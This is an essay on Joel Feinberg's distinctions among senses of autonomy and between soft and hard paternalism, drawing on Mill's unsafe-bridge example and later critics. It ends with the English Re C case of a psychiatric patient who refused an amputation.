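# Autonomy as capacity, as actual condition and as sovereign right

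## What autonomy can mean, and two kinds of paternalism

Autonomy is self-government. The word joins the Greek terms for "self" and "law", and it probably described states that made their own laws before it described persons. Philosophers now use it mostly of individuals, and disputes over schooling, medical ethics and legal rights draw on it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes. People in these disputes often mean different things by it. A doctor who says that a stroke has destroyed a patient's autonomy is talking about the patient's mind. A lawyer who says that a hospital violated a patient's autonomy is talking about what the hospital had a right to do, and the patient's mind may have been sound.

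The American philosopher Joel Feinberg separated four such meanings in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* (1983), a lecture on constitutional law. In it he argued that the right the US Supreme Court had been calling "privacy" is really a right of personal autonomy. He gave a much fuller account in *Harm to Self* (1986), one volume of a larger work on the reasons that can justify criminalizing conduct. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, calls the book arguably the most influential contemporary work on its subject. Feinberg asked a fairly narrow question, whether a legislature may restrict people's liberty to protect them from themselves, but the distinctions he drew to answer it apply well beyond the criminal law.

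### Four senses of one word

Autonomy as capacity is the ability to govern oneself, which Feinberg understands chiefly as the ability to make rational choices. A woman who can compare two job offers, see the drawbacks of each and pick one has this ability, but her newborn son does not.

Autonomy as a condition means actually governing one's own life. The same woman has it if she took the job for reasons of her own and runs her days as she sees fit. She has much less of it if her husband takes her wages and decides whom she may visit, even though her ability to choose is unchanged.

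Autonomy as right, which Feinberg also calls personal sovereignty, is the authority to decide within one's own domain. The woman has the right to turn down both jobs even if everyone who knows her thinks it a mistake, and even if they are correct.

The remaining sense is autonomy as an ideal of character, which Feinberg derives by narrowing the condition of autonomy. A colleague whom people admire for thinking for herself and standing by her principles comes close to it. The condition needs narrowing because a cruel or selfish person can govern himself well, and because some traits that go with self-government become faults in excess. Extreme self-reliance, for instance, makes people useless in any common project. Feinberg's ideal is an authentic individual whose self-determination is as complete as membership in a community allows. This ideal matters less than the other senses for deciding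 when one person may overrule another, since people don't have to be admirable to have the right to govern themselves.

Some philosophers suspect that a single idea underlies these senses of autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests the idea of a person who acts, reflects and chooses on the basis of factors that are somehow her own, but it also reports that some theorists prefer to speak of separable dimensions of autonomy. Writing on automated decisions uses similar divisions. *Algorithms and Autonomy*, for example, distinguishes a capacity, its exercise, successful self-government and a right. Whether or not the senses share a common core, in practice a person can have autonomy in one sense and lack it in another.

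### How the senses depend on one another

According to Feinberg, nobody can have the condition or the right of autonomy without some capacity for it. But a person can have the capacity and the right without the condition. An unwilling slave may have an excellent mind and every right to direct her own life while someone else directs it. Feinberg also supposes that a person could in theory have the capacity and the condition without the right. He gives no example, and one would be hard to find if people have the right if and only if they have the capacity, as he says all defenders of a natural right to self-government believe.

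Capacity and condition vary from person to person, but the right does not. If the right rests on capacity, why do people with more capacity not have more of the right? Feinberg answers with a competence threshold, an idea he takes from the philosopher Daniel Wikler. Some tasks require a minimum of ability, and any ability above that minimum is, for that task, "simply an unused surplus". Here the task is living one's own life according to one's own values. Legal powers are also all-or-nothing. Weddings conducted by a clever minister are no more valid than those conducted by any other minister, and even a brilliant legislator cannot marry couples without the legal power to do so.

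Feinberg sets the threshold low enough to include virtually everyone except infants, people in irreversible comas and people with the gravest mental impairments. Someone just above it may manage her life badly, much as an independent country may be badly governed. Only people above the threshold can be foolish, since a newborn cannot make choices at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that responsibility, equal political standing and protection against interference all depend on a basic kind of autonomy, so any believable account of it has to cover most adults. That is a good reason to keep the threshold low, but it does not by itself prove that ability above the threshold is irrelevant.

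Autonomy as an actual condition depends partly on luck, because illness, poverty or a stronger neighbour can take away a person's control over her life. Bad luck occasionally helps, as when a person with nobody to help her learns to rely on herself. Otherwise, the condition is mostly a matter of character. Feinberg lists twelve elements, among them self-possession, individuality and integrity, and admits that they share only a family resemblance.

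Authenticity is the most important aspect of autonomy for any discussion of influence. An authentic person's tastes, opinions and values are her own. Feinberg's example of an inauthentic person is a man who looks sickly in green but buys only green shirts because green is in fashion. A man who never questions the rules his parents taught him, and feels guilty at the thought of doing so, is no more authentic. Authenticity depends on whether a person can and does examine her convictions and change them for reasons of her own. She cannot examine them all at once, because she needs some settled convictions to reason from.

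Philosophers have tried to make this test more exact. On one influential proposal, associated with Harry Frankfurt, a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it on reflection, meaning that she wants it to be the desire she acts on. The main objection, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that manipulation that shapes a person's desires can also shape her reflective approval of them, and if that approval needs a further approval, the regress never ends. Some philosophers respond by asking how the person came to have the desire. Authenticity is therefore easier to describe than to verify, especially in someone whose surroundings have influenced her for years.

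Self-control is the internal side of self-government. A person with no master may still have desires that pull her in every direction, much as a country with no foreign ruler may still be in anarchy. Feinberg compares reason to a traffic officer who lets each desire through in turn. Initiative means starting projects of one's own. Someone who spends the time between activities "sitting by the telephone", waiting for others to suggest the next one, may lead a full life that nobody else controls, but she depends on others more than a self-governing person would wish.

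People are responsible for what they do autonomously, and being held responsible also makes them more autonomous. Feinberg gives the example of adults raising a child, who set her tasks that require judgement and persistence and then hold her to account for the result. John Stuart Mill, whose *On Liberty* (1859) underlies much of Feinberg's argument, similarly thought that the capacities for judgement and choice, like muscles, grow stronger only through use.

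### The person as a sovereign nation

Feinberg returns to politics to explain the right. An independent nation is sovereign over its territory, and he proposes to think of a person as sovereign over a personal domain in the same way.

A person's domain includes her body, and her consent is both necessary and sufficient for what is done to it. Surgeons may not operate on her against her will, and if she wants an operation that will make her infertile and a surgeon is willing, the state violates her sovereignty by forbidding it. The domain also includes her property and a margin of privacy around her body, which protects her from unwanted sights, sounds and intrusions at home but shrinks to nothing on a crowded street. Its core is the decisions that shape her life, such as what to study, what work to do, whom to marry, which religion to follow and whether to have children.

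Feinberg draws the border of a person's domain using Mill's distinction between choices that mainly and directly affect the chooser and choices that directly affect others. He imagines a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and wakes up fresh for work. The man's colleagues may be sad for him, and he could spend his evenings on something more useful to the world, but Feinberg thinks these effects are far too remote to put the drinking outside the man's domain. He notes that it would be absurd for one country to invade another for failing to stimulate the world economy. A policeman who is drunk on duty, however, is outside his own domain because his drinking directly affects others.

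Grill considers the border between conduct that affects only oneself and conduct that affects others largely an unsolved puzzle. Almost everything a person does has some effect on others. Also, the fact that conduct affects only the person herself does not show that it is wrong for others to restrict it to protect her. Feinberg has a fair answer to the first point: day and night are different even though dusk lies between them. The second point is harder for him because he has to explain why the border should matter so much morally. He concedes that he cannot prove the doctrine. He expects readers to recognise it in how they think about their own lives, in protests such as "no one else's business", so his argument is about as strong as that recognition.

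On this model, even a small trespass violates sovereignty. One foreign fishing boat in a nation's waters violates its sovereignty just as truly as a squadron of fighter jets over its capital, although the jets are far more serious. So if the choice to wear a seat belt lies within the personal domain, a law requiring seat belts violates a driver's sovereignty outright. Feinberg advises anyone who wants to permit such laws to define the personal domain more narrowly, around the critical decisions of a life, rather than describe the law as a small invasion that convenience can outweigh. Other philosophers dispute his view that the right is absolute within the personal domain.

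The comparison with nations has an obvious weakness, since states have invoked sovereignty to keep outsiders from intervening while they killed their own people. Feinberg argues that individuals have a stronger claim to sovereignty than nations do. Outsiders may step in to protect the people who make up a nation, because those people have rights, but the organs, desires and purposes that make up a person have no rights for an outsider to defend.

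Sovereignty also differs from local autonomy, which is self-government that a higher authority grants and can take back. Feinberg's examples are Scotland and Wales, which the British state may let run some of their own affairs while it keeps ultimate authority. Sovereignty is whole and held by right, while local autonomy is a privilege that covers only some matters. Teenagers fall somewhere between the two. Their parents can withdraw permission to borrow the car or stay out past midnight, but Feinberg thinks a near-adult also has a minimum of self-government that no parent granted.

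Recent work on assistive technology draws the same contrast. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes an option to pause from a recognised right to slow down, with spaces, policies and tools that make slowing down possible. Its "autonomy" is close to Feinberg's local autonomy, but its "sovereignty" includes both authority and material support, which Feinberg would keep separate.

### The right and de facto freedom

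He distinguishes them using the idea of de facto freedom, which depends on the number and importance of the options open to a person, regardless of who opened them. An option is open to her when nothing prevents her from taking it and nothing forces her to take it. Her wishes and beliefs do not affect how many options her circumstances contain. Obstacles can also lie within the person. For example, an alcoholic who longs to refuse a drink but finds himself accepting it is free to act as he chooses but not to choose as he wishes.

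An act can increase a person's de facto freedom while violating their sovereignty, or reduce that freedom without violating their sovereignty. If well-meaning strangers drag a man out of a police state and into a liberal democracy against his will, they give him far more options but violate his sovereignty. A woman who gives away everything she owns loses a great many options, but she is exercising her own sovereignty. Feinberg finds the same pattern in treatments that alter what a person is able to choose. A claustrophobe who agrees to hypnosis gains options, while a man who agrees to brain surgery for uncontrollable rages, knowing that it may leave him docile and passive, may lose nearly all of his. Neither treatment violates the patient's sovereignty if the patient voluntarily consents, but either would without consent, even if it left the patient freer.

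De facto freedom is also distinct from autonomy as condition. An heir who could live anywhere and do anything has a lot of de facto freedom, but he has little autonomy if he does whatever his friends suggest. A monk who chose a strict rule after long thought has given up most of his options, but he may still govern himself very well. Feinberg says that voluntary commitments should not count against autonomy as condition, at least until a person has so many that she loses control of her own affairs.

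### Soft and hard paternalism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines an act as paternalistic when someone interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy without her consent, and only because he believes that it will benefit her or protect her from harm. Laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets are the usual example. A paternalistic law can also penalize someone other than the person it protects. A law against lending at 50 per cent interest punishes the lender, but *Harm to Self* treats it as paternalism toward the borrower, who wanted the loan and cannot have it.

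Hard paternalism is the view that even a competent adult's voluntary choice may be overridden for that person's own good. A hard paternalist holds that preventing self-harm is always a relevant reason to restrict a choice by law, though other reasons, including respect for autonomy, may outweigh it. The case for this view is serious because self-inflicted injuries hurt as much as others, and many laws that most people find sensible are hard to explain in any other way. The worry is where to stop, because the same reasoning seems to support banning whiskey and fried food and making exercise compulsory.

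Soft paternalism is the view that we may protect people from harming themselves only when their choice is not voluntary enough, or while we find out whether it is. Ignorance, coercion, drugs and derangement all reduce voluntariness, and how voluntary a choice must be depends on what is at stake. Feinberg describes a man who drunkenly agrees to a dangerous proposal without knowing the facts. A soft paternalist would stop the deal that night. If the man agrees again the next morning, sober and fully informed, only hard paternalism could justify stopping it.

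Feinberg thought that soft paternalism was "really no kind of paternalism at all". A soft paternalist asks only whether a choice is really the person's own, not whether it is unwise or dangerous. If a normally calm man takes a hard drug, becomes frenzied and reaches for a butcher's knife to cut his own throat, the people who hold him back are not opposing his will, since the frenzy is as foreign to him as an attacker would be. The philosopher Tom Beauchamp had concluded that soft paternalism was just the ordinary principle of preventing harm to others. Feinberg disagreed, because when a man endangers only himself there is no second person to arrest. He would have preferred the name "soft anti-paternalism" but reluctantly kept the standard term.

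That may be slightly too quick, because, as Grill points out, people can reasonably resent interference even with conduct that is not fully voluntary. Many would rather make their own small mistakes than have someone watching for them, and a careless act may suit a person who is content to be careless. It is also tempting to call a choice involuntary merely because it looks foolish, which lets hard paternalism pass as soft paternalism.

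Economists often use "soft paternalism" for any mild measure, such as enrolling employees in a pension plan that they can easily leave. Feinberg's distinction between soft and hard paternalism depends on whether the person is acting voluntarily, not on how mild the measure is. Tackling a sleepwalker at a cliff edge is therefore soft, while a small fine for not wearing a seat belt is hard if its purpose is to protect a driver who knows the risk. "Weak" and "strong" paternalism differ in another way. Weak paternalism corrects the means people choose for their own ends, and strong paternalism corrects the ends themselves.

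Some defenders of hard paternalism appeal to autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument that a state may keep people from mind-destroying drugs because restricting their autonomy now preserves it in the long run. This argument uses "autonomy" in two senses. The ban preserves a capacity, and perhaps the condition that depends on it, but it restricts a right if the user is competent and knows the risk. The argument might still succeed, but its defender has to explain why protecting the capacity justifies overriding the right. That step is easy to miss when both are called "autonomy".

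| Sense of autonomy | Does it come in degrees? | What damages it | What builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Yes | Brain injury, severe illness, drugs that destroy the mind | Growing up, education, practice in choosing |
| Condition | Yes | Coercion, poverty, illness, unthinking conformity, passivity | Opportunity and luck, responsibility, the habit of examining one's own convictions |
| Right (personal sovereignty) | No; everyone above the competence threshold holds it equally | Others violate it by overriding a voluntary choice within the personal domain, however trivial; total loss of capacity ends it | Reaching the threshold confers it, and nothing adds to it afterwards |

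## The unsafe bridge: how voluntary must a dangerous choice be?

In *On Liberty*, Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that the authorities know to be unsafe, when there is no time to warn him. Mill says that a public officer, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The exception matters because Mill firmly opposed paternalism. If ignorance of a danger can justify seizing someone, perhaps drunkenness, grief or wishful thinking can too.

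Feinberg adds a man who is about to sprinkle arsenic on his eggs in the belief that it is table salt. The man voluntarily shakes the bottle over his breakfast, but he does not voluntarily poison himself. Feinberg calls the first description of the act "thin" and the second "thick", because the second includes a consequence the man did not expect. The thick description is the one that matters when others are deciding whether to interfere. Pope (2010), in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*, gives the parallel case of someone about to eat an apple that only a bystander knows is poisoned. A bystander who knocks the apple away does not stop the person from doing what they wanted, because they did not want to eat a poisoned apple.

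### Stop, find out, inform, let go

The officer at the bridge does not know that the man is mistaken. The man may want to fall, or may have a reason to cross that is worth the risk to him. The officer presumes that people rarely walk onto a failing bridge on purpose. That presumption justifies stopping the man, but not holding him for long. The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* describes the restriction as temporary and justified by the man's ignorance.

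Next the officer has to find out whether the man knows about the bridge and is fit to use that knowledge. Mill's examples of people who are unfit are children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think. If the man didn't know, the officer tells him. If he is drunk, the officer waits until he is sober. If the man then says he understands the bridge may collapse and wants to cross anyway, the officer has to let him. Soft paternalism likewise doesn't justify stopping a man at breakfast who fully understands that the bottle contains arsenic and wants it.

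Feinberg worried about how officials would conduct the inquiry. He imagines a policeman who stops a man from chopping off his own hand with an axe, and a tribunal that later investigates. The tribunal should ask only whether the choice is really the man's, and it should collect evidence wherever it can, including from him. It should not make him prove that he is calm and sane, which Feinberg says would be a dubious compliment to his autonomy. Even a bad reason from the man helps if it makes his act more intelligible.

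Few kinds of conduct support such a strong presumption. Feinberg names some forms of self-mutilation that psychiatrists treat as probable symptoms of psychosis, and common-sense cases such as taking arsenic or crossing an unsafe bridge. He does not include suicide, because he thinks people kill themselves for such different reasons that we cannot tell from the intention alone whether the choice is voluntary. Others may still step in to check, but their justification is that death is grave and final.

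### The perfectly voluntary choice

To say how voluntary a choice must be, Feinberg first describes one that lacks nothing. He collects every factor that lawyers or moralists ever take into account and sorts them under five headings:

- The chooser is competent, so she is not an infant, comatose, insane or severely intellectually disabled. (Doctors and courts have their own tests for this.)
- She does not choose under coercion or duress, which includes threats, natural dangers, coercive offers and pressure from a much stronger bargainer.
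- Nobody has manipulated her by subtler means, such as subliminal or post-hypnotic suggestion.
- She does not choose because of ignorance or a mistaken belief, either about her circumstances or about the likely consequences of her options.
- Her circumstances are not temporarily distorting. She is not acting on impulse, exhausted, agitated, in the grip of a passion or a mood, drugged, in pain, compulsive or severely short of time.

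Feinberg expects readers to recognise every condition but struggle to remember a choice of their own that met them all. The conditions also make little sense as universal requirements. Someone can voluntarily take an aspirin while in pain from a headache. A man who stops doing favours for a person who has wronged him may decide this in anger, and the decision is still his. If false beliefs about consequences always cancelled voluntariness, nobody who lost a bet would have gambled voluntarily. Judges at a boxing match have only a minute to decide, but they still decide voluntarily. The conditions can even conflict, as when slight tiredness calms someone's nerves and helps her think clearly. Feinberg concludes that the complete model may describe nothing in the real world.

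Aristotle offers two more realistic standards, and Feinberg rejects both. By the first, an act is voluntary if the person does not do it under compulsion or through ignorance of the circumstances. Aristotle understood compulsion very narrowly, so a captain who throws his cargo overboard to save the ship acts voluntarily, and so does a man who commits a crime because a tyrant is holding his children. Infants, animals, drunkards and people in a rage can also act voluntarily. Feinberg accepts that this standard made sense for Aristotle, who wanted to know which acts deserve praise or blame. We may well praise the captain's judgement, for example. But a soft paternalist who used this standard would have to let a drunk man step off a cliff he could see, so it is too weak for Feinberg's purpose.

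Aristotle's idea of a deliberately chosen act is much more demanding, since deliberation takes time, information, a clear head and well-developed reason. Feinberg had used this standard in his 1971 article *Legal Paternalism*, and critics objected. By 1986 he agreed that it was too high. People do many risky things on the spur of the moment, or when they are excited or low, and if none of those acts counted as voluntary enough, the state could interfere with nearly all of them. Soft paternalism, though more liberal in name, would then permit much the same interference as hard paternalism.

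### The variable standard

Feinberg's solution is to vary the threshold of voluntariness according to what is at stake. Acts range from completely involuntary to perfectly voluntary, and the threshold is the point at which a choice is voluntary enough to be immune from interference. Feinberg offers rules of thumb for setting it.

First, the riskier the conduct, the more voluntary it must be. Risk here combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is. If a man is about to spread cherry jam on his toast, thinking it is strawberry, a friend may mention it but should not seize the knife. If a very drunk man wants to jump into a shallow, icy pond that he thinks is a warm pool, others should warn him but not hold him back. If the water is instead a stream deep enough to drown in, a bystander should hold him back and question him carefully.

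Feinberg also compares a 20 per cent chance of serious injury, which he calls real but low, with a 50 per cent chance, which requires a higher standard of voluntariness. He gives no example, but suppose a woman who has had two beers wants to dive off a rock into a river while her friends cheer. She knows there are boulders under the surface. If the chance of serious injury is 20 per cent, a stranger might stop her, ask whether she has seen the boulders, and step aside if she answers sensibly. She is a little drunk and excited, so her choice is far from perfectly voluntary, but it may well be voluntary enough.

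Now suppose that the river is lower and the chance is 50 per cent, but the woman, the beer and her answer are the same. This time her answer may not be enough, and the stranger could reasonably insist that she climb down to look at the boulders and wait for the beer to wear off. If she still wants to dive after that, he has to let her, even though the danger has not changed. The higher risk justifies a more thorough check but not a veto. Although the risk is two and a half times the earlier 20 per cent, the dive need not be two and a half times as voluntary, since Feinberg doubts that voluntariness comes in units. If the worst likely outcome were a few scratches, a much lower standard of voluntariness would be enough at either probability.

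Feinberg argues that a soft paternalist can allow more interference when the possible harm is greater, although this can look like hard paternalism in small doses. The soft paternalist wants to prevent harm that people have not truly chosen to suffer or to risk. Anyone who judges another person's state of mind may be wrong, and a mistake is more serious when the harm is worse, so it makes sense to take more care.

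The worth of the goal, by contrast, must not affect how voluntary the choice has to be. If the stranger raises the standard because he thinks diving is a silly reason to take the risk, he has substituted his own values for the woman's. But if she doesn't know there is a deeper pool around the bend, her choice of this one is less voluntary than it seemed. He should tell her about it, and if she still prefers this one, he should let her dive.

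Feinberg's second rule is that the harder a harm is to reverse, the more voluntary the choice must be. A person can recoup lost money or recover from many illnesses, but if officials wrongly conclude that a suicide is voluntary, they can never correct the error. The two rules sometimes conflict. Death may be no great harm to an old patient in terrible pain from an incurable disease, so Feinberg would accept a lower standard for that patient than for a depressed young person. But because death is always irrevocable, the standard never falls very far. He also treats starting an addictive drug as practically irrevocable, so he wants the person to take the risk to heart, perhaps by meeting people in the late stages of addiction, and not be just dimly aware of it. If she does this and still wants the drug, her choice is voluntary.

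Finally, the standard depends on the background conditions we judge the choice against. Feinberg describes a prisoner who has served nine years of a fifty-year sentence. The authorities offer to cut the sentence to ten years if he spends twelve months as a subject in a dangerous medical experiment. He has hardly any choice compared with a free man, but judged as a prisoner he may choose quite voluntarily, provided that nobody has drugged, beaten or deceived him. Feinberg says that the purpose of the inquiry determines which background to use. This is sensible, but it leaves the inquirer a good deal of discretion.

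### Unreasonable choices can be voluntary

All of this would be pointless if foolish choices automatically counted as nonvoluntary, so Feinberg distinguishes irrational choices from unreasonable ones. Irrational choices, in the relevant sense, come from a gross failure of thought, such as a delusion or a plan that plainly defeats the person's own aims. Unreasonable choices are those other competent people would not make, usually because they would weigh the considerations differently.

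Judging a risk involves five considerations: how likely the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the person is to reach her goal, how much the goal matters to her, and whether she could reach it more safely. Outsiders can often assess four of these as well as she can, or better, but they are badly placed to assess how much the goal matters to her. No expert can tell a climber what reaching the summit of Everest is worth to her, or an aspiring novelist whether a book is worth two years without an income. An observer who calls such a person unreasonable may only be ranking her goals as he would rank his own.

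Some people are unreasonable by temperament. A gambler who prefers a short, exciting life to a long, careful one may never have deliberated about it, but his choices express him faithfully, and Feinberg counts them as voluntary. He says the same of many weak-willed choices, such as when we know better but do the convenient thing out of laziness. In an example Feinberg borrows from the philosopher Richard Arneson, psychotherapy might cure Heathcliff, in *Wuthering Heights*, of his self-destructive passion for Catherine, and he would probably reason better afterwards, but it would still be wrong to force it on him.

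| | Voluntary enough | Not voluntary enough |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasonable risk** | Driving to work. Nobody would interfere. | Ordering a sandwich while drunk. Nobody would interfere. |
| **Unreasonable risk** | Smoking for pleasure with full knowledge of the dangers. Hard paternalists would interfere, and soft paternalists would not. | Speeding while drunk on an empty private road. Both would interfere. |

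Feinberg works through the difference in three versions of a conversation between Dr Doe and Mr Roe, who wants a drug that Doe says will harm him. In the first, Roe denies that it will. This is a disagreement about medical fact, and the state may back the doctor. In the second, Roe says that he wants to be harmed. This reply is odd enough to raise a suspicion of mental illness, but investigators need evidence of illness apart from the choice. Otherwise they would be inferring the illness from the choice and then using the illness to dismiss the choice. In the third, Roe accepts that the drug is harmful and says that the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg calls this the litmus test. A liberal has to let Roe have the drug, at least if it is dangerous in the way that decades of smoking are dangerous. If it gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by an agonising death, we would again doubt Roe's ability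 to reason. The state may tax cigarettes and repeatedly confront smokers with the medical facts, but it may not ban smoking outright.

Motorcycle helmets are a harder case for Feinberg. His character Victor Vroom, eighteen, wears a helmet only to avoid a fifty-dollar fine. When a car turns across his path, he lands on his head, but thanks to the helmet he has only cuts and a minor concussion. Feinberg admits that helmet laws embarrass liberals and provide the strongest argument for hard paternalism. Yet he cannot say that riding without a helmet is typically nonvoluntary, since most riders are neither deranged nor grossly mistaken. He would require a safety course before granting a licence, with films of collisions, interviews with victims and a written examination, and then let riders decide. If their injuries cost the public money, the state could make them buy extra insurance.

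### Mistakes people insist on making

Arneson thought that Feinberg was too quick to conclude that a factual mistake makes a choice involuntary. He held that people have a right to make their own mistakes, and that a mistake is a person's own if she had a fair chance to avoid it. The man at Mill's bridge had no such chance. But if someone had marked the bridge "unsafe" in large letters, nobody could rightly stop him, even briefly.

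Feinberg replies with the example of a pedestrian who reads the sign, hears the policeman's warning, and declares that it is all a lie, perhaps a capitalist plot. The pedestrian is stubborn and entirely to blame for his error. But he is not choosing to risk a fall, because he does not believe there is any risk. Letting him die would be an excessive punishment for stubbornness and, Feinberg says, an odd way to respect his autonomy. So the policeman may hold him back.

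Officials could treat every disagreement with them as a factual error, so Feinberg limits the rule to cases in which the intervener comes close to certain knowledge. An inventor who straps cloth-wrapped iron wings to his arms and prepares to leap from a tall building is certainly wrong to think he can fly, and others may stop him. Dr Brink, a brilliant maverick, has spent ten years developing wings from a new plastic. Most of his colleagues doubt his data, but nobody knows for sure, so Feinberg would let him jump. This limit protects people well against ordinary officials, but it would protect them much less against a superintelligent AI that was nearly always right.

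### Can anyone draw the line?

Some philosophers think the boundary between soft and hard paternalism cannot be relied on this heavily. Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, examines Feinberg's version of the distinction and several others, and concludes that most anti-paternalists need it but it is surprisingly difficult to draw well.

The first difficulty is deciding when ignorance justifies interference. Suppose a woman doesn't know the bridge is unsafe because she never bothers to read warning signs, so her ignorance is her own fault. If the exception for ignorance covers her, it permits more interference than anti-paternalists want, because many people choose not to find things out. If it doesn't, the officer must let her walk onto the bridge. Hanna also distinguishes voluntarily taking a risk from voluntarily bringing about a harm. A daredevil who knows the bridge is unsafe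 doesn't want to fall into the river either. If Mill's man may be turned back because he does not want to fall, it is hard to see why the daredevil may not be. Hanna concludes that ignorance is irrelevant, so if we may stop a man who doesn't know of the danger, we may also stop a similar man who does, at least if stopping him would do as much good.

Feinberg answers the second argument well by asking whether a person has chosen to suffer the harm or to *risk* suffering it. The daredevil has chosen the risk, while Mill's man has chosen neither the risk nor the fall. This difference does not depend on how much good the officer would do. Feinberg's answer to the first argument is weaker. He would stop the careless woman for the same reason that he would stop the pedestrian who sees a capitalist plot, and he would rely on the requirement of near-certain knowledge to keep the exception small.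 But some people sincerely prefer not to know the odds, and making them listen overrides a choice that may be perfectly voluntary.

Cohen, reviewing Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018), reports Hanna's argument that the compulsory safety course is either justified because it serves riders' interests whatever they wish, which is a hard paternalist's reason, or wrongly restricts their liberty to decide the conditions under which they choose. Feinberg could reply that the course ensures the decision is the rider's own and leaves her free to ride without a helmet afterwards. He openly accepted compulsory education about risks. However, he cannot defend the course as a small imposition, because he holds that even a trivial trespass violates sovereignty. His position would be more consistent if riders who already understood the dangers could skip the lessons and just pass the examination.

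Emotional distress is an impairment that can surely make a choice less voluntary, but Hanna, in *Paternalism and Impairment*, argues that anti-paternalists have no convincing way of showing that autonomy fails to protect distressed choices. The category of impaired choices may also be far too wide. According to Cohen, Hanna thinks decisions to smoke nearly always involve some impaired deliberation, or a failure to give one's own values their proper weight. If imprudence is a sign of impairment, soft paternalism could justify preventing almost any imprudent act.

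In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly (2013) draws on research on cognitive bias to argue that impairment is the normal human condition. People are more willing to accept a medical procedure with a 20 per cent chance of success than one with an 80 per cent chance of failure, although the odds are identical. They think lightning is more likely to strike somebody else. Many employees stay out of a good pension plan if they have to opt in, and stay in it if they have to opt out, apparently because they never get around to choosing. Conly does not think better information would solve the problem, because there is no clear point at which a person becomes informed. Riders and smokers, for example, often "sort of know" the dangers.

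Conly begins with a case similar to the arsenic example. A man is about to drink anti-freeze that he mistakes for a sports drink, and he refuses to believe a warning. Everyone agrees that his neighbour should grab his arm. Conly thinks that many ordinary situations are essentially the same, and that competent and incompetent choosers differ in degree. She therefore argues that the state should weigh the benefits of interfering against the drawbacks. She would ban cigarettes, partly because about 20 per cent of American adults still smoked despite education and high prices.

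Feinberg would agree about the anti-freeze and that voluntariness comes in degrees. He designed the variable standard for a world in which no choice is perfect, and if a bias that everybody has were enough to make a choice nonvoluntary, every choice would be nonvoluntary. He would also insist that the person stopped at the bridge be allowed to cross once he understands the danger. If a misleading statistic has influenced a patient, the doctor can restate it and see whether she changes her mind, whereas a ban on cigarettes applies even to people who clearly understand the risk.

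Conly answers that she wants only to help people reach their own goals, and that many smokers wish they had never started. In the terms of *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023), she would correct judgements that are mistaken by the person's own standard rather than somebody else's. Feinberg does not think this is enough. He holds that when a person misjudges what matters most to him because he has trouble making up his mind, and not because of coercion or false information, the person is entitled to make that mistake.

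Smoking is still a difficult case for Feinberg. It can kill, and death is irrevocable, so his own rules require a stringent standard of voluntariness. Ordinary wishful thinking may be enough to make a smoker's choice fail that standard. He could reply that the danger is uncertain and decades away, which gives smokers many chances to reconsider. The reply is fair for smokers who can still stop, but it is hard to reconcile with his view that starting an addictive drug is nearly irrevocable.

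Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, accepts the line between soft and hard paternalism but argues that Feinberg stretched the soft kind to cover restrictions that are really hard. Feinberg would reply that he never counts the foolishness of a choice against it. He says as much about helmets, where it would have been convenient to call riders' choices nonvoluntary. But Pope's charge seems right in at least one case. Feinberg imagines that Mr Roe might be a mystic who cares about his drug-induced trances and not at all about his liver. Feinberg says that because laws have to be general, such a man would have to obey the drug laws unless he could get a special hearing. He thinks hearings are an excellent idea where they are not too cumbersome and expensive. Where they are, the law overrides the mystic's choice, even though the difficulty of holding hearings does not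 make that choice less voluntary.

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg gave a person's right to decide absolute priority over her good. Pope shows that Feinberg retreated from this view two years later, in the final volume of the series, where he allowed that paternalistic reasons always have some weight, though rarely if ever enough to override autonomy. Pope goes further and would permit hard paternalism when seven conditions are met. These include strong evidence of significant harm, a restriction that is likely to work, and the lack of a less restrictive alternative. In *Monstrous Impersonation*, Pope (2005) also urges policymakers to stop straining to show that people have "consented" to restrictions and to openly weigh the benefits against the loss of liberty.

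Openly weighing a person's welfare is more honest than calling every foolish choice involuntary. But it assumes that others may do this weighing without her consent, and Cohen points out that a reasonable person might reject that assumption. Such a person does not want to fail, but she would rather be free to fail than be stopped, because she thinks running her own life is part of what makes it good. Feinberg's procedure at the bridge suits her well, because the officer tells her that the planks are rotten and then lets her decide whether to cross.

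## A patient refuses an amputation: capacity as the gate to the right

In September 1993, staff at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital in England, noticed that a patient had a swollen leg. Court reports call him C. He was 68, had chronic paranoid schizophrenia, and had lived at Broadmoor for almost thirty years, since falling ill in prison while serving a sentence for stabbing a former partner. His right foot was gangrenous. A surgeon expected him to die very soon without an amputation below the knee, and put his chance of survival with milder treatment at no more than 15 per cent. The amputation carried a 15 per cent risk of death.

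According to *The Right to Choose* (1994), a legal commentary on the case, C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". The surgeon booked the amputation, hoping that C would change his mind, but would not go ahead without his consent. C agreed to a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, which ended the immediate danger. But the gangrene could return, and the hospital would not promise never to amputate, so C asked the High Court to forbid it.

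### The ruling in Re C

The judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, heard the case at C's bedside. C's own psychiatrist, who had known him for years, believed that his delusions left him unable to make a valid choice. They included the belief that he was "a great doctor", according to The Conversation's *Meet the man who gave you the right to say no to your doctor*. Nigel Eastman, an outside psychiatrist, thought that C's ability to decide was reduced but sufficient. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that he blamed the condition of his foot on the people treating him. The surgeon had met many patients who refused amputations and saw nothing unusual in C's state of mind.

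Thorpe preferred the outside evidence. Nobody had told C's psychiatrist that the risk of imminent death had fallen, and Thorpe thought that because she expected C to die, she had judged his ability to decide differently. Anyone who assesses capacity faces the same risk, because it is easier to doubt a patient's ability to decide when the choice looks disastrous.

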